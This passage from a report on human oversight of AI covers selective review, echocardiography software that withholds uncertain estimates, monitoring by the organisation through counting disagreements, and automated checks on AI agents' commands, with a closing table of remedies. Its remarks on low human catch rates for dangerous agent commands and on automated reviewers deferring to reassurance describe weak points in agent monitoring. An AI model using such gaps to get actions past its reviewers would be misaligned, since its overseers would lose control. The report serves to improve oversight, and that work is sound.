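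People add less when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how human review would affect the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model that could search the web and was right 86.4 per cent of the time on its own. The best policy would still send 13.9 per cent of statements to people, but it would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every case after seeing the model's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model as others did to GPT-4o in 2024, which nobody has tested.

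Selective review has a serious weakness with fragile machines because it works only if the machine is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. If the machine is confidently wrong in new conditions, people won't see the cases that most need their review. The fact-checking experiment could not reveal this problem because all its statements came from the same collection. Sending people a random sample of the confident cases would help, and would also show whether the machine's confidence is still reliable.

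### When software withholds its own estimates

Another approach is to check the input for problems instead of relying on the machine's stated confidence. Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, tried this with EchoNet and PanEcho, two programs that analyze ultrasound videos of the heart. Both estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A low value can indicate heart failure.

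The researchers trained a separate model on past cases to predict how large a program's error would be, using numerical features that a neural network had computed from each video. If the predicted error exceeds a limit, the software withholds its estimate and a clinician has to measure the value. A hospital with enough staff to do the extra measurements can set a stricter limit.

The table shows the average error, in percentage points of ejection fraction, when the software made estimates for different shares of the examinations. These results use the features that worked best, which came from EchoNet.

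| Share of examinations with an AI estimate | EchoNet | PanEcho |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5.62 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.45 |

The software could partly predict its own failures, but clinicians would have to measure half of the examinations to reduce EchoNet's average error by about one point. For PanEcho, withholding the riskiest tenth of examinations made no difference. PanEcho was trained on far more varied data, and Kabra and colleagues suggest that its errors may be more scattered and so harder to predict. If that is generally true, selective review could become harder as machines improve.

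Because the study used old records and had no human reviewers, it can't show how well clinicians would do on the withheld examinations. Some of those examinations had poor images that would be difficult for anyone to read. The error-predicting model learned from past mistakes, so it might miss a new kind of failure.

### What an organisation can see

The same ultrasound study shows why some oversight has to happen above the level of the individual reviewer. Kabra and colleagues grouped 4,010 videos by similarity and looked for groups in which the programs made unusually large errors. One group was scans made with a contrast agent, a substance that makes the heart easier to see. EchoNet, whose training data had contained no such scans, was off by an average of 14.8 points on this group and put nearly every patient between 50 and 70 per cent, whatever the true value.

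A cardiologist who saw one such estimate might realise it was wrong, but would have little reason to suspect the whole category. The failure also disproportionately affected people with obesity, who accounted for about 52 per cent of the examinations in this group, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

Gaube and colleagues call finding such patterns systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of single outputs. It may happen over days or weeks and can lead to retraining the system or redesigning the job around it. They also describe a compliance layer, such as a hospital officer who responds to patient reports by ordering developers to retrain a model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly assigns monitoring to hospitals, because a doctor working alone can't detect a gradual change in the machine's performance.

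An organisation can sometimes detect a fall in the machine's accuracy before it has the right answers, by counting how often people disagree with the machine. This works only if people record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. In the earlier example of physicians and an AI classifying heart sounds, the two should disagree on about 224 sounds in 1,000 when the AI is 96 per cent accurate, and on about 272 if its accuracy falls to 88 per cent.

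Recording a physician's first judgement is useful even when it doesn't improve the decision at hand, because a hospital can count how often these judgements disagree with the AI. One physician who hears ten heart sounds a day would never notice a rise from 2.2 disagreements to 2.7. But a hospital that collects 1,000 judgements can be fairly confident that an increase of 48 disagreements is not chance. In the heart-sound experiment, this count would have revealed that the AI was failing.

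*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. These counts would also give an organisation the figures it needs for the break-even condition.

Monitoring finds a problem only after some people have received bad decisions, and it may miss failures that affect few people. When disagreement increases, someone has to investigate whether the machine, the patients or the staff have changed, and they need the authority to switch the system off in the meantime. An alert is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. Officials reportedly ignored automatic warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.

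### Should automated checks replace routine approvals?

AI agents can send far more approval requests than people can review carefully. One proposal is to let automated checks handle routine steps and have people review only plans and high-stakes actions.

Reviewers' time is probably better spent on the few actions that could do lasting harm, or on questioning the assumptions behind a plan, than on checking every command. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user stops 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, as the testers did in Anthropic's study. The user will then review about 7,400 commands for every dangerous one they stop, which takes more than ten hours at five seconds each.

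The main objection is that people will become less familiar with the work. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that people remember information better if they produced it themselves, so clinicians who rely on AI to write their notes may recall less about their patients. A programmer who sees only an agent's plans may likewise forget how the code works and judge the plans less well. When the automated check refers a difficult case to the programmer, they may not understand it.

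This is a serious objection to keeping people away from the work, but it is a weaker defence of routine approvals, because someone who approves hundreds of commands with barely a glance isn't learning much about the code either. To keep their knowledge fresh, people should write some of the code themselves or properly examine a small sample of the agent's work. No one has yet compared these arrangements over a year or more, so the long-term effect on people's judgement is unknown.

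Deciding which steps count as routine is also hard. Commands that look harmless individually can be dangerous together, and a model that sorts commands by risk can be fragile too. Organisations can reduce these risks with fixed rules that don't depend on a model, such as requiring a person to approve any deletion of a backup.

Automated reviewers may also have a form of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether AI models that look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on reassurance from another program. One remedy it tries is having the models commit to an answer first, as researchers have done with people. An organisation that replaces a human reviewer with an automated one should therefore plant errors for the new reviewer as well.

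The table sets out the failure that each remedy addresses and the strength of the evidence for it.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making rejection as easy as approval | Reviewers let errors pass to save effort | Moderate: a large experiment, but on data labelling |
| Explanations | Reviewers can't tell why the machine made a recommendation | Mixed: useful when quick to check, but can make errors more convincing |
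| Judging first and other cognitive forcing | Anchoring and automation bias | Mixed: clear gains in two experiments, none for heart sounds or violence risk |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Uncritical approval of plans | Limited: one experiment on writing tasks |
| Displays of mode and next action | Mode errors and automation surprises | Strong on the need, weak on which displays work |
| Displays of uncertainty | Too much or too little trust in a recommendation | Mixed: small or no benefit on average, better results in some trials |
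| Planted errors | Unknown catch rate, complacency | Strong as a measurement of familiar failures, weak as a way to improve review |
| Training with wrong advice | Failure to recognise a machine's errors | Weak: mostly recommendations, and general courses have disappointed |
| Rotation | Approval fatigue and boredom | Weak: plausible, but fatigue explains only some missed errors |
| Practice by hand | Deskilling | Weak: sensible, but with little direct testing |
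| Selective review | False overrides and wasted attention | Good in fact-checking, unproven when a machine is confidently wrong |
| Monitoring by the organisation | Gradual failures and errors concentrated in one group | Good for finding problems, weaker on whether anyone acts in time |
| Automated checks for routine approvals | Approval fatigue and low catch rates | Moderate: one large company study, with long-term effects unknown |
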